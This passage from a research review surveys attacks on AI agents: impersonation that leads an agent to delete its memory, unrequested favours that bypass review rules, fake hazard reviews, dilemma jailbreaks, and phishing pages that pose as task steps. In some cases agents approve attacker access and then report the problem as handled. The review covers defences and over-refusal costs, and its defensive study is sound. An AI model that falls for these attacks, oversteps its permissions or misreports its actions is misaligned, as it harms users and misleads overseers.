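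In another test, several students' agents each asked for the professor's availability on one weekday. In every run, the professor's agent shared it and also named the events in the calendar. Each request looked harmless, but together the replies exposed the whole week.

Each percentage seems to be based on ten runs, and Chugh and colleagues refined the deceptive prompts on GPT-5.4 before trying them on Opus, so the two columns are not a fair comparison of the models. The researchers link the agents' susceptibility to deception to training for helpfulness, but they also point out that nobody had told the professor's agent how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting. An agent without this information might cancel a meeting even if it had little tendency to please people.

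### Is helpfulness the cause?

Poor identity checks could explain some of these failures. In one case from Shapira and colleagues, a researcher took the display name of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account was not the owner's and refused. In a new private channel, where it couldn't see the earlier conversation, Ash accepted the name and deleted its own memory files. It would have been right to obey its real owner, so its mistake was about who was speaking. Poor identity checks don't explain the dispute over the public post, where Ash knew that the person complaining was not its owner and gave way anyway.

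Missing permission limits are harder to assess as a cause. Removing the agent's access to the emails would have prevented the leak, but that doesn't explain why the agent complied. Among the agents sharing code, every favour was within the helper's permissions, but those permissions let it edit more than its own task required.

Plain instruction-following is the closest alternative to helpfulness as an explanation, since helpful and obedient models both do what people ask, but they should behave differently when nobody asks them. In the tests by Choudhury and colleagues, between 81% and 89% of the favours by DeepSeek-V4 Flash responded to requests addressed only to the reviewer. When GPT-6 Luna's requesters had to use the reviewer, its helpers still volunteered favours on 61% of tasks, which went against the instruction about reviewed changes. Obedience doesn't explain these results well,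 though it does fit some of the behaviour in *Agents of Chaos*, where agents carried out strangers' requests that had no clear purpose and didn't benefit the agents' owners.

Choudhury and colleagues also varied how many turns a helper had for each task. Helpers did favours on 86% of tasks with 15 turns and on 43% with eight. With four turns they did no favours, although they still completed 98% of their own tasks. When the researchers kept the four-turn limit but told helpers to assist the requester when possible, helpers did favours on 87% of tasks.

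The helpers could therefore have helped in four turns but put their own work first. This comes close to the counterfactual test described earlier, because the researchers changed only the helper's objective. The difference was 87 percentage points, though the experiment measured favours rather than harm. The experiment doesn't fully separate helpfulness from obedience, since the researchers changed the objective by giving an instruction.

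A cleaner experiment would fix the agent's permissions and let it verify who is asking. Researchers would then send the same requests to versions of one model that differ only in how strongly developers trained them to help, or adjust the model's trust in others internally. They would also need harmless requests to check that the less helpful version wasn't doing less of everything. None of these studies did this, and Wei and colleagues could not have with GPT-4 or Claude because they had no access to those models' training.

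The volunteered favours are the best evidence so far that helpfulness itself contributes to rule-breaking. Concealment explains the customer-service results at least as well as helpfulness does, and the scheduling failures could come largely from missing checks and incomplete instructions.

### What a less helpful model would cost

Making a model less willing to help would stop some attacks, but it would also make the model less helpful to everyone else. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried, and it also refused a harmless request in the same format. Tests made up only of harmful requests, such as Franco's, can't detect this problem, because a model that never answered anything would get a perfect score.

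The drawback is clearer with the rule that limited agents to their own tasks, which ended the harmful favours but also stopped requesters from finishing any task that needed a change to someone else's file. This is the worst case, because the reviewer was absent throughout. With a working reviewer, the rule would mostly cause delays.

Suppose an airline's agent handles 1,000 refund requests, 20 of them fraudulent. It grants all the honest requests and half of the fraudulent ones. A stricter version grants only two of the fraudulent requests but wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones, so it prevents eight more frauds and turns away 49 honest customers. The change is worthwhile only if a fraud does more than about six times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

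Better training can improve both figures. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. The agents that received feedback about broken services likewise did less harm while continuing to help. Zhang's scripts contain only attacks, so they can't show whether a customer-service agent has improved in this way. A benchmark that could show this would also have to include honest customers who are entitled to a refund.

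## False dangers that exploit an agent's caution

Attackers can exploit an agent's objective to avoid harm just as they can exploit an objective to achieve something. If an agent stops, refuses or rejects an option whenever it sees signs of danger, an attacker can steer it by faking those signs. The agent's caution then causes the harm, as when a self-driving car blocks a road or a booking agent turns down every honest provider.

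### Harmless objects beside the road

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to stop self-driving cars with objects that shouldn't affect them. They studied the *behavioural planner*, the part of the software that decides whether to keep going, stop or change lanes. They assumed an attacker who couldn't tamper with the car but could add ordinary things to the scene, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles or another moving vehicle.

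One flaw was in Apollo, an open-source driving system. Its planner checked whether a lane was clear like this:

1. It started with the lane's left and right edges.
2. It added a safety margin of 0.4 metres to any stationary object nearby. If the margin reached into the lane, the planner moved that side of the usable space inwards.
3. If the remaining space was narrower than the car, 2.11 metres by default, it treated the lane as blocked.

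The narrowest city lanes are 2.7 metres wide. With a box just outside each edge, the usable width is

$$2.7 - 0.4 - 0.4 = 1.9 \text{ metres}$$

so the car stops. On a single-lane road it stays there for good, although it could drive down the middle with about 30 centimetres to spare on each side. One box alone would leave 2.3 metres, which is enough. Moving both boxes 11 centimetres further from the lane would also reopen it.

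The planner's objective of keeping clear of obstacles stops the car only because the planner applies the same margin everywhere and doesn't balance the small risk of passing close to a box against the harm of never arriving. A margin of 29 centimetres would let the car through, but it would also bring the car closer to real obstacles. Slowing down as the gap narrows would probably be a better fix.

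To find such flaws automatically, Wan and colleagues needed a way to recognise excessive caution, since stopping for a box in the middle of the lane is correct. They wrote *planning invariants*, rules that specify a driving situation, conditions on the surrounding objects, and what the car should do whenever those conditions hold. In the example, the car is following a lane, every object is stationary and outside the lane, and the car should keep driving. For lane following in general, the rule is

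$$\text{every nearby object meets its conditions} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the car does not stop}$$

The conditions depend on the object. A pedestrian must stay off the road and show no intention of entering it. Another vehicle must be behind the car or irrelevant to its route. Wan and colleagues based these conditions on common driving norms, including those in a driver's handbook.

The testing program, PlanFuzz, adds random objects to a recorded scene and moves any that break the conditions to the nearest permitted place. It then runs the planner and measures how close the planner's code came to making the wrong decision. In the lane example, a usable width of 2.2 metres is closer to causing a stop than a width of 2.6 metres. PlanFuzz keeps the scenes that came closest, varies them and tries again.

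It found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and another open-source system, Autoware. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could otherwise keep it from reaching its destination, and one could trigger an emergency stop. In simulations, one car stopped permanently at an empty junction, and another abandoned a necessary lane change because of a vehicle that was only following it.

PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code, and Wan and colleagues did not test the attacks on commercial robotaxis. The planners they tested used hand-written rules with sharp thresholds, which a planner that learned from examples might not have. But the invariants don't depend on how a planner works inside, so developers could use the same ones to check a learned planner.

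### Traffic cones and robotaxis

Real robotaxis have stopped for harmless objects too. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes because of traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. Its display showed that it had detected its surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspected that the planner was at fault. Remote operators tried to help twice and made things worse.

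In 2023, a protest group called Safe Street Rebel began stopping robotaxis in San Francisco by putting traffic cones on the bonnets of cars run by Waymo and Cruise. The local station KION reported that the group had stopped dozens of cars in two weeks and that the cones triggered the cars' safety system, leaving each one stuck until a technician arrived. Neither company answered questions from the broadcaster KQED about why cones could disable the cars, and it is unclear whether either changed its software in response to the protests.

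Traffic cones could still trap driverless cars three years later. A man in Denver has been using cones and his own car to trap Waymo cars and throwing eggs at them. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police attribute about 30 such incidents to him since Waymo began service there in September 2026. Waymo has had to take cars out of service for cleaning and estimated its costs at about $2,000.

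These cases may not all exploit caution. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) gives two explanations for why the cones work: that the cars treat cones as marking areas they must not enter, and that cones block their cameras. If a cone works by blocking a camera, it disables the car without exploiting its caution, much as jamming a drone's motors does. A simple test would be to put a plain object of the same size in the same place. If the car stopped for that too, the cone's meaning wouldn't matter. In Denver, the man's own car was also a real obstacle.

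Making robotaxis less wary of cones would create other dangers. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because their software had repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November after more cars entered active construction zones, and the company stopped freeway service across the US. Waymo then issued another recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

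A self-driving car should be able to dismiss a cone on its bonnet fairly easily, because no road crew closes a lane that way. A row of cones on the road is much harder to dismiss, since it may look exactly like a real closure.

### Invented hazards in ordinary reviews

Someone who stops a robotaxi gains little beyond the disruption, but an attacker gains more if an agent's caution leads it to choose something the attacker sells. *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack on agents that recommended travel services. The attacker could post reviews on public pages but had no access to the model or its instructions.

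The researchers wrote 50 requests for each of ten kinds of service, including diving centres, taxis and cooking classes. With each request, the agent received a page of reviews and listings, a quarter of them planted. The planted reviews described an invented hazard at the legitimate providers and recommended the attacker's listing for a fictitious company. They contained no instructions to the model.

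In the matched controls, Zendel and colleagues put other reviews in the same places on the page, in the same numbers.

| Planted reviews | Requests for which the agent chose the attacker's listing |
|---|---|
| Invented hazard | 60.4% |
| Complaint of unethical conduct | 8.2% |
| Favourable review of the attacker's listing | 6.8% |
| None | 0.7% |

The controls count against three other explanations for the 60.4%. The agents almost never chose the listing from a clean page, so the result doesn't reflect an existing preference for it. Favourable reviews had little effect, so praise from many reviewers doesn't explain it either. Accusing the company's rivals of unethical conduct did no better than praise, allowing for chance, so not just any accusation was enough.

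Zendel and colleagues tested the complaint on four models, but the favourable review and the clean page on only three. In the main experiment, invented hazards succeeded about 54% of the time on those three models, so the gap remains large.

The controls still don't prove that the agents were acting out of caution. A traveller choosing a taxi has more reason to care about unsafe brakes than about the owner's ethics, so the hazard reviews may have worked partly because they were more relevant. A closer control would be an equally relevant complaint that involved no danger, such as a driver who usually fails to turn up. Another useful test would keep the hazard reviews but change the agent's objective, for example by asking it for the cheapest provider regardless of risk.

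### Hazards compared with praise and authority

On six models, Zendel and colleagues compared invented hazards with two other kinds of planted claim: authority claims that an official body endorsed the attacker's listing, and quality claims that the attacker's provider was better, with a detailed comparison of the providers.

| Model | Hazard | Quality | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
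| Grok 4.3 | 53.7% | 73.6% | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.7% | 87.9% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.5% | 73.5% | 90.7% |

Agents looking for a good provider were about as easy to mislead with false claims of quality as with false hazards. Averaged over all six models, quality claims succeeded 69% of the time and hazards 66%, with quality claims doing better on four of the six. The favourable reviews in the controls succeeded much less often than these quality claims, probably because they praised the listing without comparing it with its rivals.

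Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception. It resisted most of the planted claims but was more than twice as likely to fall for a claim about a hazard as for one about quality. This result from a single model is weak evidence that models with strong training to avoid harm are more vulnerable to false warnings. Zendel and colleagues did not compare versions of a model with different amounts of safety training.

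The agents' written answers suggest that false hazards and quality claims worked differently. When a false hazard succeeded, the agent had usually ruled out a legitimate provider because of it, in 97% to 99% of successes on four models and 70% to 75% on the other two. Quality claims had this effect in at most 28% of their successes. The agent mostly kept considering every provider and ranked the attacker's first. A language model classified these answers, and it agreed with a human on 90% of outcomes but only moderately on the agents' reasoning.

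Invented hazards also often evaded two filters that developers use against indirect prompt injection. Both filters look for commands, and a false review doesn't contain one. Without a filter, injected commands succeeded 66.0% of the time, slightly more often than hazards. ProtectAI's filter let through all the hazard reviews and 54% of the injections, while Lakera Guard let through 78% of the hazard reviews and 16% of the injections. After filtering, hazards would succeed 1.7 to 4.4 times as often as injections, depending on the filter.

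### Live browsers and fewer planted reviews

The researchers also put a poisoned page online and asked four commercial browser agents for a recommendation, 20 times for each attack.

| Browser agent | Invented hazard | Injected command |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 100% | 20% |
| Perplexity's Comet | 60% | 0% |
| OpenAI's Codex browser | 20% | 0% |
| Brave's assistant | 100% | 100% |

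These trials show that the attack can work on finished products, but they give only rough rates. Codex's four successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 44%, and the difference between four and none could be chance. Brave's assistant chose the listing every time under both attacks, but Zendel and colleagues report no trials with a clean page, so it might have chosen the listing anyway.

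An attacker may need to plant only a few reviews on a popular page, where writing a quarter of them would be difficult. On a page of 120 reviews, the attack succeeded in 74% of trials with four planted reviews and 78% with 32. These figures combine two models on one kind of service. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose the attacker's listing almost every time regardless of the number of planted reviews, while Grok 4.3 chose it in 52% of trials with four and 64% with 32.

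The attacker's reviews also have to reach the agent. When an agent searched nine or ten pages, two of which contained planted reviews, the attack succeeded for 30% to 57% of requests with keyword search. With a search that compares meanings, it succeeded for 1% when the agent read one or three pages and 31% when it read five.

### Requiring corroboration

Zendel and colleagues found that a short addition to the agent's instructions stopped most of these attacks. Under this addition, the agent must treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources make it, or if the accounts making it closely resemble each other in wording, timing or story. The agent may mention an unverified claim but needs independent support before ruling out a provider on safety grounds.

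The researchers tested this corroboration requirement on three models and three kinds of service. The attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. The agents still mentioned the invented hazard in 98.4% of answers, but they ruled out a provider because of it in only 4.0%, down from 90.9%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite remained the most vulnerable, at 8.7%.

This improvement suggests that false hazard claims work by making the agent rule out honest providers. But the new instructions also warn the agent that reviews may be coordinated or promotional, which could make it suspicious of all the planted text. Testing the same instructions against false quality claims would show how much of the improvement came from the rule about hazards.

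The attackers in this test did not adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew the rule could spread the same story across more accounts and websites, vary the wording more, and post over a longer period. This would take more work than posting four reviews, but the study doesn't show how much more.

The requirement also has a drawback when a lone warning is true, which Zendel and colleagues acknowledge but did not measure. The first customer to discover a new danger has no one to back them up and is a very small minority on a page of 120 reviews. Three survivors of the same crash may post similar stories on the same day, and an agent following the rule could treat them as a coordinated group. The agent can still pass on their warning, but it may book the dangerous provider anyway.

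A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let p be the probability that a lone warning is true, H the expected harm from using a dangerous provider, and C the cost of passing over a safe one. The agent should avoid the provider when

$$pH > (1-p)\,C$$

Suppose a dangerous diving centre has a 1% chance of causing an injury worth $100,000, so the expected harm H is $1,000, and a safe alternative is $20 worse. The agent should switch if more than about 2% of lone warnings are true. Waiting for corroboration would be a mistake here even if most such warnings were false.

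This calculation assumes that the alternative is safe, and the attacker exploits that assumption by naming a replacement in the same review. An agent could act on the warning but ignore the reviewer's recommendation. If the planted reviews accused every honest provider, the agent could ask the user rather than choose the one company left. These precautions would reduce what a rival gains from false warnings, although honest providers would still lose some bookings.

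### Moral dilemmas

Some jailbreaks exploit a model's aim of avoiding harm more directly than those that set helpfulness against safety rules. The attacker presents a dilemma in which refusing a request seems to lead to a worse outcome than answering it, so the harmful answer looks like the lesser evil.

In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Chua, Thai and colleagues (2025) automated such attacks with a second model that continued the conversation over several turns. Once the target had defended the harmful option as morally justified, the attacking model asked questions that built on that commitment. Success rates ranged from 14% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 87% on GLM-4-Plus, though a different multi-turn attack reached 37% on Claude. All the models tested are now old.

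These results don't show how much the dilemma itself contributed, because persistence over several turns also helps an attacker. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks*, came closer by sending the same harmful requests in a single message, with and without added conflicts. Some prompts contained dilemmas. Others set two of the model's aims against each other, such as completeness and simplicity, and told it which to favour. On one set of requests, called AdvBench, the success rates were:

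| Model | Request alone | With conflicting aims | With dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 4.0% | 49.2% | 41.7% |
| Llama-Nemotron 8B | 37.5% | 44.2% | 50.5% |

Conflicting aims worked slightly better than dilemmas on QwQ, so moral stakes weren't necessary to get past its safety training. The prompts with conflicts also told the models to put a detailed answer in their reasoning, which may explain part of the increase. The dilemma prompts combined several kinds of pressure, including rewards and penalties for the model itself. A better control would keep the wording of a dilemma but make the consequences of refusing trivial. If the attack still worked, concern about harm would not be the cause.

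### What probes found inside the models

Chua and colleagues also examined what happens inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, during these attacks. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a set of numbers, called *activations*, to the next. The researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that use a layer's activations to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also measured how far the activations pointed in a *refusal direction*, calculated from the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless prompts.

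The refusal signal stayed strong through the layers for a plain harmful request. For a harmful dilemma, it was strong in the early layers but much weaker in the middle ones, where harmful and harmless dilemmas produced similar activations. The researchers then converted each layer's activations into predicted words, as though that layer were the last. For dilemmas, the probability of words that begin a refusal rose briefly and then fell, staying low from about layer 16 to 30 in the Llama model.

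They concluded that the models detect the harm early but that reasoning about the dilemma suppresses the signal. But the evidence for early detection is mixed. In a separate test on other jailbreaks, probes from early layers detected only 9% to 20% of the attacks, compared with 62% to 77% for probes from layers 20 to 24.

In successful attacks, the refusal signal was strong again at the final layer, yet the model still gave a harmful answer. Chua and colleagues suggest that the middle layers determine the model's words before the signal returns. But a model selects each word only after the final layer has run, so a signal there should still be able to affect the choice. The refusal direction may be a poor predictor of what the final layer will produce.

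The researchers used these findings to design a defence that adjusts the model's later layers when a detector finds harmful intent. The defence trains the model to discuss the ethics of a dilemma without giving usable instructions. On the Llama model, the success rate of dilemma attacks fell from 66% to 1%, but the model also refused 60% of the harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, up from 42%. When the researchers also trained it on whole attack conversations, it resisted every dilemma attack and refused only 19% of the harmless requests. However, its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 61% to 51%. The training examples came from the same automated attack as the test, so another kind of dilemma might still succeed.

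## Phishing pages that pose as a step in the user's task

A *false prerequisite* is a harmful action presented as a step the agent must take to finish its principal's task, like the identity check in the survey. It differs from a false warning, which makes the agent rule out an option. Phishing pages use false prerequisites on people. Someone who wants to see a bank statement types a password into a copy of the bank's login page, because logging in normally comes first.

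### How a false step enters the task

In one test by Wu and colleagues, a user asks a browser agent to apply for a job. The user gives the agent an ID number and mentions that the official application needs no sensitive information. The attack then runs through the agent's ordinary loop:

1. **Reading.** The agent clicks a button to start a quick application, and a pop-up appears in the same style as the rest of the page. It asks for an ID number.
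2. **Planning.** The application isn't finished, the pop-up is in the way, and the model has the number. Entering it looks like the next step.
3. **Acting.** The browser types the number and submits it.

The agent never has to choose between the user's goal and the attacker's. Genuine sites also interrupt tasks with logins and confirmation codes, so an agent that refused every unexpected step would finish very little. Often, the agent's only evidence of which steps are necessary is the page the attacker wrote.

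The step can be harmful because the task doesn't need it, as with the ID number. It can also be a necessary step, such as logging in, that sends the information to the wrong recipient. A false login is harder to spot because the task does require the agent to enter the password, but on a different page.

### Five hundred tasks with a harmful step

Wu and colleagues call their attacks AgentBait. They built pages for shopping, job applications, travel planning, surveys and email, and added a harmful action to each: granting a permission, downloading an untrusted file, giving away personal information, or giving away highly sensitive information. They used five kinds of persuasion to get the agent to take these actions, including false authority, urgency and text that presented the action as the next step. They used five versions of the user's prompt for every combination, which made 500 tasks.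 They ran each task on all five frameworks, the open-source programs that let GPT-4o operate a browser.

Two measures distinguish the versions of the prompt. *Environment consistency*, α, is 0 if the page contradicts something the user has told the agent, and 1 if it doesn't. *Intention consistency*, γ, is −1 if the harmful action conflicts with the user's goal, 0 if it seems to fit but goes too far, and 1 if it matches the goal. The average success rates were:

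| | Action conflicts with the goal (γ = −1) | Action seems to fit (γ = 0) | Action matches the goal (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page contradicts the user's facts (α = 0) | 53.4% | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| No contradiction (α = 1) | 55.4% | 75.2% | Not an attack |

The overall average of 67.5% includes tasks in which the action already matched the user's goal. Some of these are real phishing, because the right information goes to the wrong recipient. In others, the agent may have done what the user asked on a page that made a doubtful claim, such as a discount that the official site doesn't offer. Leaving these tasks out lowers the average to 64.1%, so they don't explain the high success rate.

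When the page contradicted the user's facts, the attack's success rate fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points, so the agents made little use of information that could have exposed the page.

The user's goal mattered more. Attacks succeeded about 20 percentage points less often when the harmful action conflicted with the goal than when it seemed to fit. Wu and colleagues varied this by changing the prompt rather than the page, which makes the comparison close to the counterfactual test. However, many of the conflicting prompts also prohibited the harmful action, for example by ruling out downloads, which may explain much of the drop. More than half of the attacks with conflicting prompts still succeeded.

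The agents were more careful with obviously sensitive information. Attacks to obtain a card or ID number succeeded 56.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for attacks to obtain a permission, such as camera access. Average success rates varied less between frameworks, from 62.6% to 72.0%.

These figures come from tests of an old model on simplified pages. On copies of 26 real websites, the success rate was 12.4% lower, mainly because the agents clicked the wrong elements, went to other sites or crashed on the more complicated pages.

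### Does the step have to fit the task?

Wu and colleagues used a course registration form to test the effect of wording. The user asked the agent to register for course A, and the form ended with a harmful step. In three conditions, they added a sentence introducing that step.

| Framework | No added text | Step needed for course A | Step optional for course A | Step needed for course B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
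| Browser Use | 67% | 83% | 58% | 42% |
| Skyvern-AI | 67% | 92% | 83% | 58% |
| Agent-E | 58% | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| SeeAct | 33% | 75% | 50% | 42% |
| LiteWebAgent | 50% | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| **Average** | **55.0%** | **78.4%** | **65.0%** | **48.4%** |

Text that fitted the task raised the average by 23 points, and the rate rose on every framework. Text about another course lowered it by 7 points, which Wu and colleagues interpret as partial resistance. They don't give the number of runs, but every percentage matches a whole number of runs out of 12, which would make 60 runs per condition. If so, the 23-point rise is unlikely to be chance, while the 7-point drop easily could be.

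Even without any persuasion, agents took the harmful step in 55% of runs, so the added sentence accounts for less than a third of the 78.4% rate. The user's task may have contributed to the 55%, because an extra field in a registration form is already a false step, and an agent may fill it in just to complete the registration. The experiment varied the attacker's wording but not the user's task, so it can't show how much the task contributed. Researchers could measure that by keeping the form and asking the agent only to report when the course begins.

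Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, found that wording also affected how often attacks succeeded against six models released in 2025. They planted text in copies of sites such as Gmail, LinkedIn and Amazon, and counted an attack as successful when the agent clicked the attacker's link or button. In one experiment, they changed at most a fifth of the text so that it referred to the user's task. The success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food-delivery task, with 210 runs per condition.

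The effect varied between models. On the calendar task, successful attacks rose from 3 in 35 to 15 against DeepSeek-R1 and from 1 to 2 against GPT-5, which never clicked in the food-delivery task. Korgul and colleagues describe these two tasks as the most vulnerable in the benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with the tasks' low attack success rates before the change. They also warn against generalising from such a small sample.

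The bait's appearance mattered even more than its wording. On a single email task, buttons succeeded in 46% to 66% of runs, depending on the model, while links succeeded in 6% to 9%. This may be because a button looks more like part of the site's own procedure.

Korgul and colleagues combined appeals to authority or popularity with jailbreak techniques, so most of the planted texts weren't pure false prerequisites. Text that told the agent to ignore its instructions succeeded least often, in about 15% of runs, compared with 31% for the most successful technique. This fits the idea that an attacker does better by leaving the user's task in place, but differences in wording between the techniques could also explain the gap.

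### Harmful steps offered as help

A false step can look optional. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) call planted commands that pose as guidance *task-aligned injections*. (A different team ran *Agents of Chaos*.) The *Mind the Web* researchers built a website about European cities, posted comments on it as any visitor could, and gave agents harmless tasks such as summarising a page.

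One comment claimed that joining an online meeting would lead to a better summary. Do Browser, an agent that runs as a browser extension, joined the attacker's meeting with the user's camera and microphone on, and gave improving the summary as its reason. OpenAI's Operator left the site for another after a comment claimed the page was out of date.

Operator usually asked the user before it posted anything, but it posted an embarrassing comment without asking when the user said they would be away and asked it to handle the summary "end-to-end". This is a realistic request, because many people want an agent so that they can leave it to work alone. Operator was also less likely to raise a warning or ask for confirmation when the planted text recommended an action instead of ordering it.

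The tests on Operator and Do Browser show that these attacks could work on finished products in 2025, but don't give success rates. The reported rates of 80% to 100% come from further tests of Browser Use, an open-source framework, with models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers ran 20 trials for each combination of attack and model, and sometimes reworded an attack to suit a model.

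The study also had no matched control that gave the same instruction without connecting it to the task, so it can't show how much the connection helped. One of the nine kinds of attack told Operator to disregard the page and summarise information about New York, which replaces the task rather than posing as a step in it.

### Approving access the task never named

Online services often let outside programs use a customer's account once the customer clicks a button on a *consent screen*. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested whether a browser agent would click that button for an attacker.

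The user was already signed in and asked the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. In a two-sentence note on the page, the attacker claimed that the work couldn't continue until someone cleared an access review. The agent followed a link to a consent screen, approved an outside program's access to the account, and reported that it had dealt with the problem. In another scenario, the user asked for any pending set-up tasks in a guide, and the attacker's note gave a web address where the service should send the account's billing events.

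Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 took the harmful action in all 73 attack runs and in none of the 92 runs with a harmless note. In the consent scenario, though, the harmless page also had no link to the consent screen, so the agent had little opportunity to approve anything. The control for the set-up scenario was better because it kept the link to the settings page, and the agents took the action in none of its 20 runs. A closer control for the consent scenario would keep the link and mention the review without calling it an obstacle.

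The perfect success rate also depends on the model and the note. On another version of the pages, GPT-5.4 approved access in only 4 of 10 runs. When Hossen made the wording less direct and moved the note into small print, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access in 4 of 10 runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

This attack exploits the agent's task and makes the agent a confused deputy that uses the user's signed-in session to approve whatever the attacker's page specifies. In a variation, the user authorised access to one workspace, but the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong workspace in all 5 runs, while GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch in all 8 of its runs.

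Hossen tested a framework on a local server, not a finished product. But Hossen also describes an earlier demonstration from 2025, in which the browser company Brave used a comment on a public page to make Perplexity's Comet browser read a one-time password from the user's email and post it online. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), once a task had begun, Comet carried on without asking for approval, whereas ChatGPT Agent required it for sensitive operations. Requiring approval gives the user a chance to notice a request they never made.

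### Differences between models

The main experiment by Korgul and colleagues ran the same 630 combinations of task and attack on each of six models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 67% |

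Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22% of ordinary tasks and may often have failed to reach the bait, so its low attack success rate is weak evidence of resistance. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 performed well and also had low attack success rates, so better agents aren't necessarily easier to trick. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, while those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 carried over only 39.1% of the time. An attack that works on the most resistant model will therefore probably work on less resistant ones too.

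More recent models also differ widely. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six models as email agents. All six safely handled every phishing message from older public collections. The study then used another model to write new messages and improve its method based on each agent's responses. These messages posed as routine work, such as a colleague asking for an access token before a planned system change, and were not allowed to include commands to override the agent's instructions.

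Qwen3.7-Plus's score rose from 0.12 before this optimisation to 0.95 after it, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed phishing with compliance. The scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed much less. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 often failed to identify the messages as phishing but complied less often than Qwen. The agents only chose actions and drafted replies, so the test didn't measure how many secrets they would have sent.

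*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly with false logins. It recorded what seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, submitted to imitation websites when acting as agents. In some scenarios, the user asked the agent to log in at an address that turned out to be false. In others, the user only asked it to sort an inbox, and one of the emails linked to a false login page. Every model gave away account information in both settings, so a false login can work even when the user never mentions logging in.

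The benchmark's strict definition of a leak includes sending a password to the correct site over an unencrypted connection or after a security warning, which is careless but doesn't involve a false site.

*ScamWorld* (2026) rebuilt real scam sites and found that false login pages deceived newer models in about 4% to 10% of runs, compared with 11% to 35% for scams overall. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

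### Checking each step against the user's request

Since a false step relies on the page to say what the task requires, one defence is to work out what the task requires before the agent sees the page. Wu and colleagues built a program called SUPERVISOR that does this and checks each action before the browser carries it out:

1. A language model reads the user's request and sets two limits. One covers the kinds of action the task needs: browsing, riskier clicks such as downloads, or entering and submitting information. The other covers the most sensitive information it needs: ordinary text, personal details, or identifiers such as card numbers.
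2. When the agent proposes an action, SUPERVISOR classifies what the action would do, since a click might start a download. It also classifies any text the agent is about to enter.
3. It compares the page with the facts the user has supplied. If the user said to reply to a particular email address, an address with one extra letter fails the check.
4. It blocks any action that exceeds a limit or contradicts those facts.

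A request to read product reviews would therefore allow browsing but not entering a card number. SUPERVISOR reduced attack success by an average of 78.1% compared with the undefended agents. In a separate test on 100 tasks, between 16.6% and 18.2% of attacks still succeeded, depending on which of seven models ran the checks. Tasks took 7.7% longer on average, and agents completed 79.0% of ordinary tasks, down from 81.7%.

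The test favours the defence, because the prompts often included the fact that the page contradicted. In the job application, the user had said that the official process needed no sensitive information, which few real users would think to mention. When the user asked the agent only to "complete the form", SUPERVISOR allowed personal information and failed to block a malicious field. The ordinary tasks also came from a general web benchmark rather than genuine versions of the attack pages, so they don't show how often SUPERVISOR would block a real employer's request for an ID number.

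Hossen moved the check from the agent's software to the service that receives the request. Before the agent starts, the service gets a list of what the user's task authorises, such as one program's access to one account, and rejects everything else. This check stopped all 70 attacks and allowed all 73 actions that users had requested.

Giving Claude Haiku 4.5 the same rule as a written instruction worked much less well, and 7 of 10 consent attacks still succeeded. When the page's code labelled the planted note as untrusted, only 1 in 10 succeeded. Real attackers don't label their notes, so testing with such labels can make an instruction look far more protective than it is.

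The service's check did not correct the agent's mistake. The agents sent the forbidden request in all 70 runs, and in 49 of the 53 consent runs the agent ended by telling the user to approve the access. A user who followed that advice would complete the attack by hand. The check also needs an accurate list, and Hossen's program could extract one from only two forms of request. The check would also reject a genuine web address that appeared on the page but not in the user's request.

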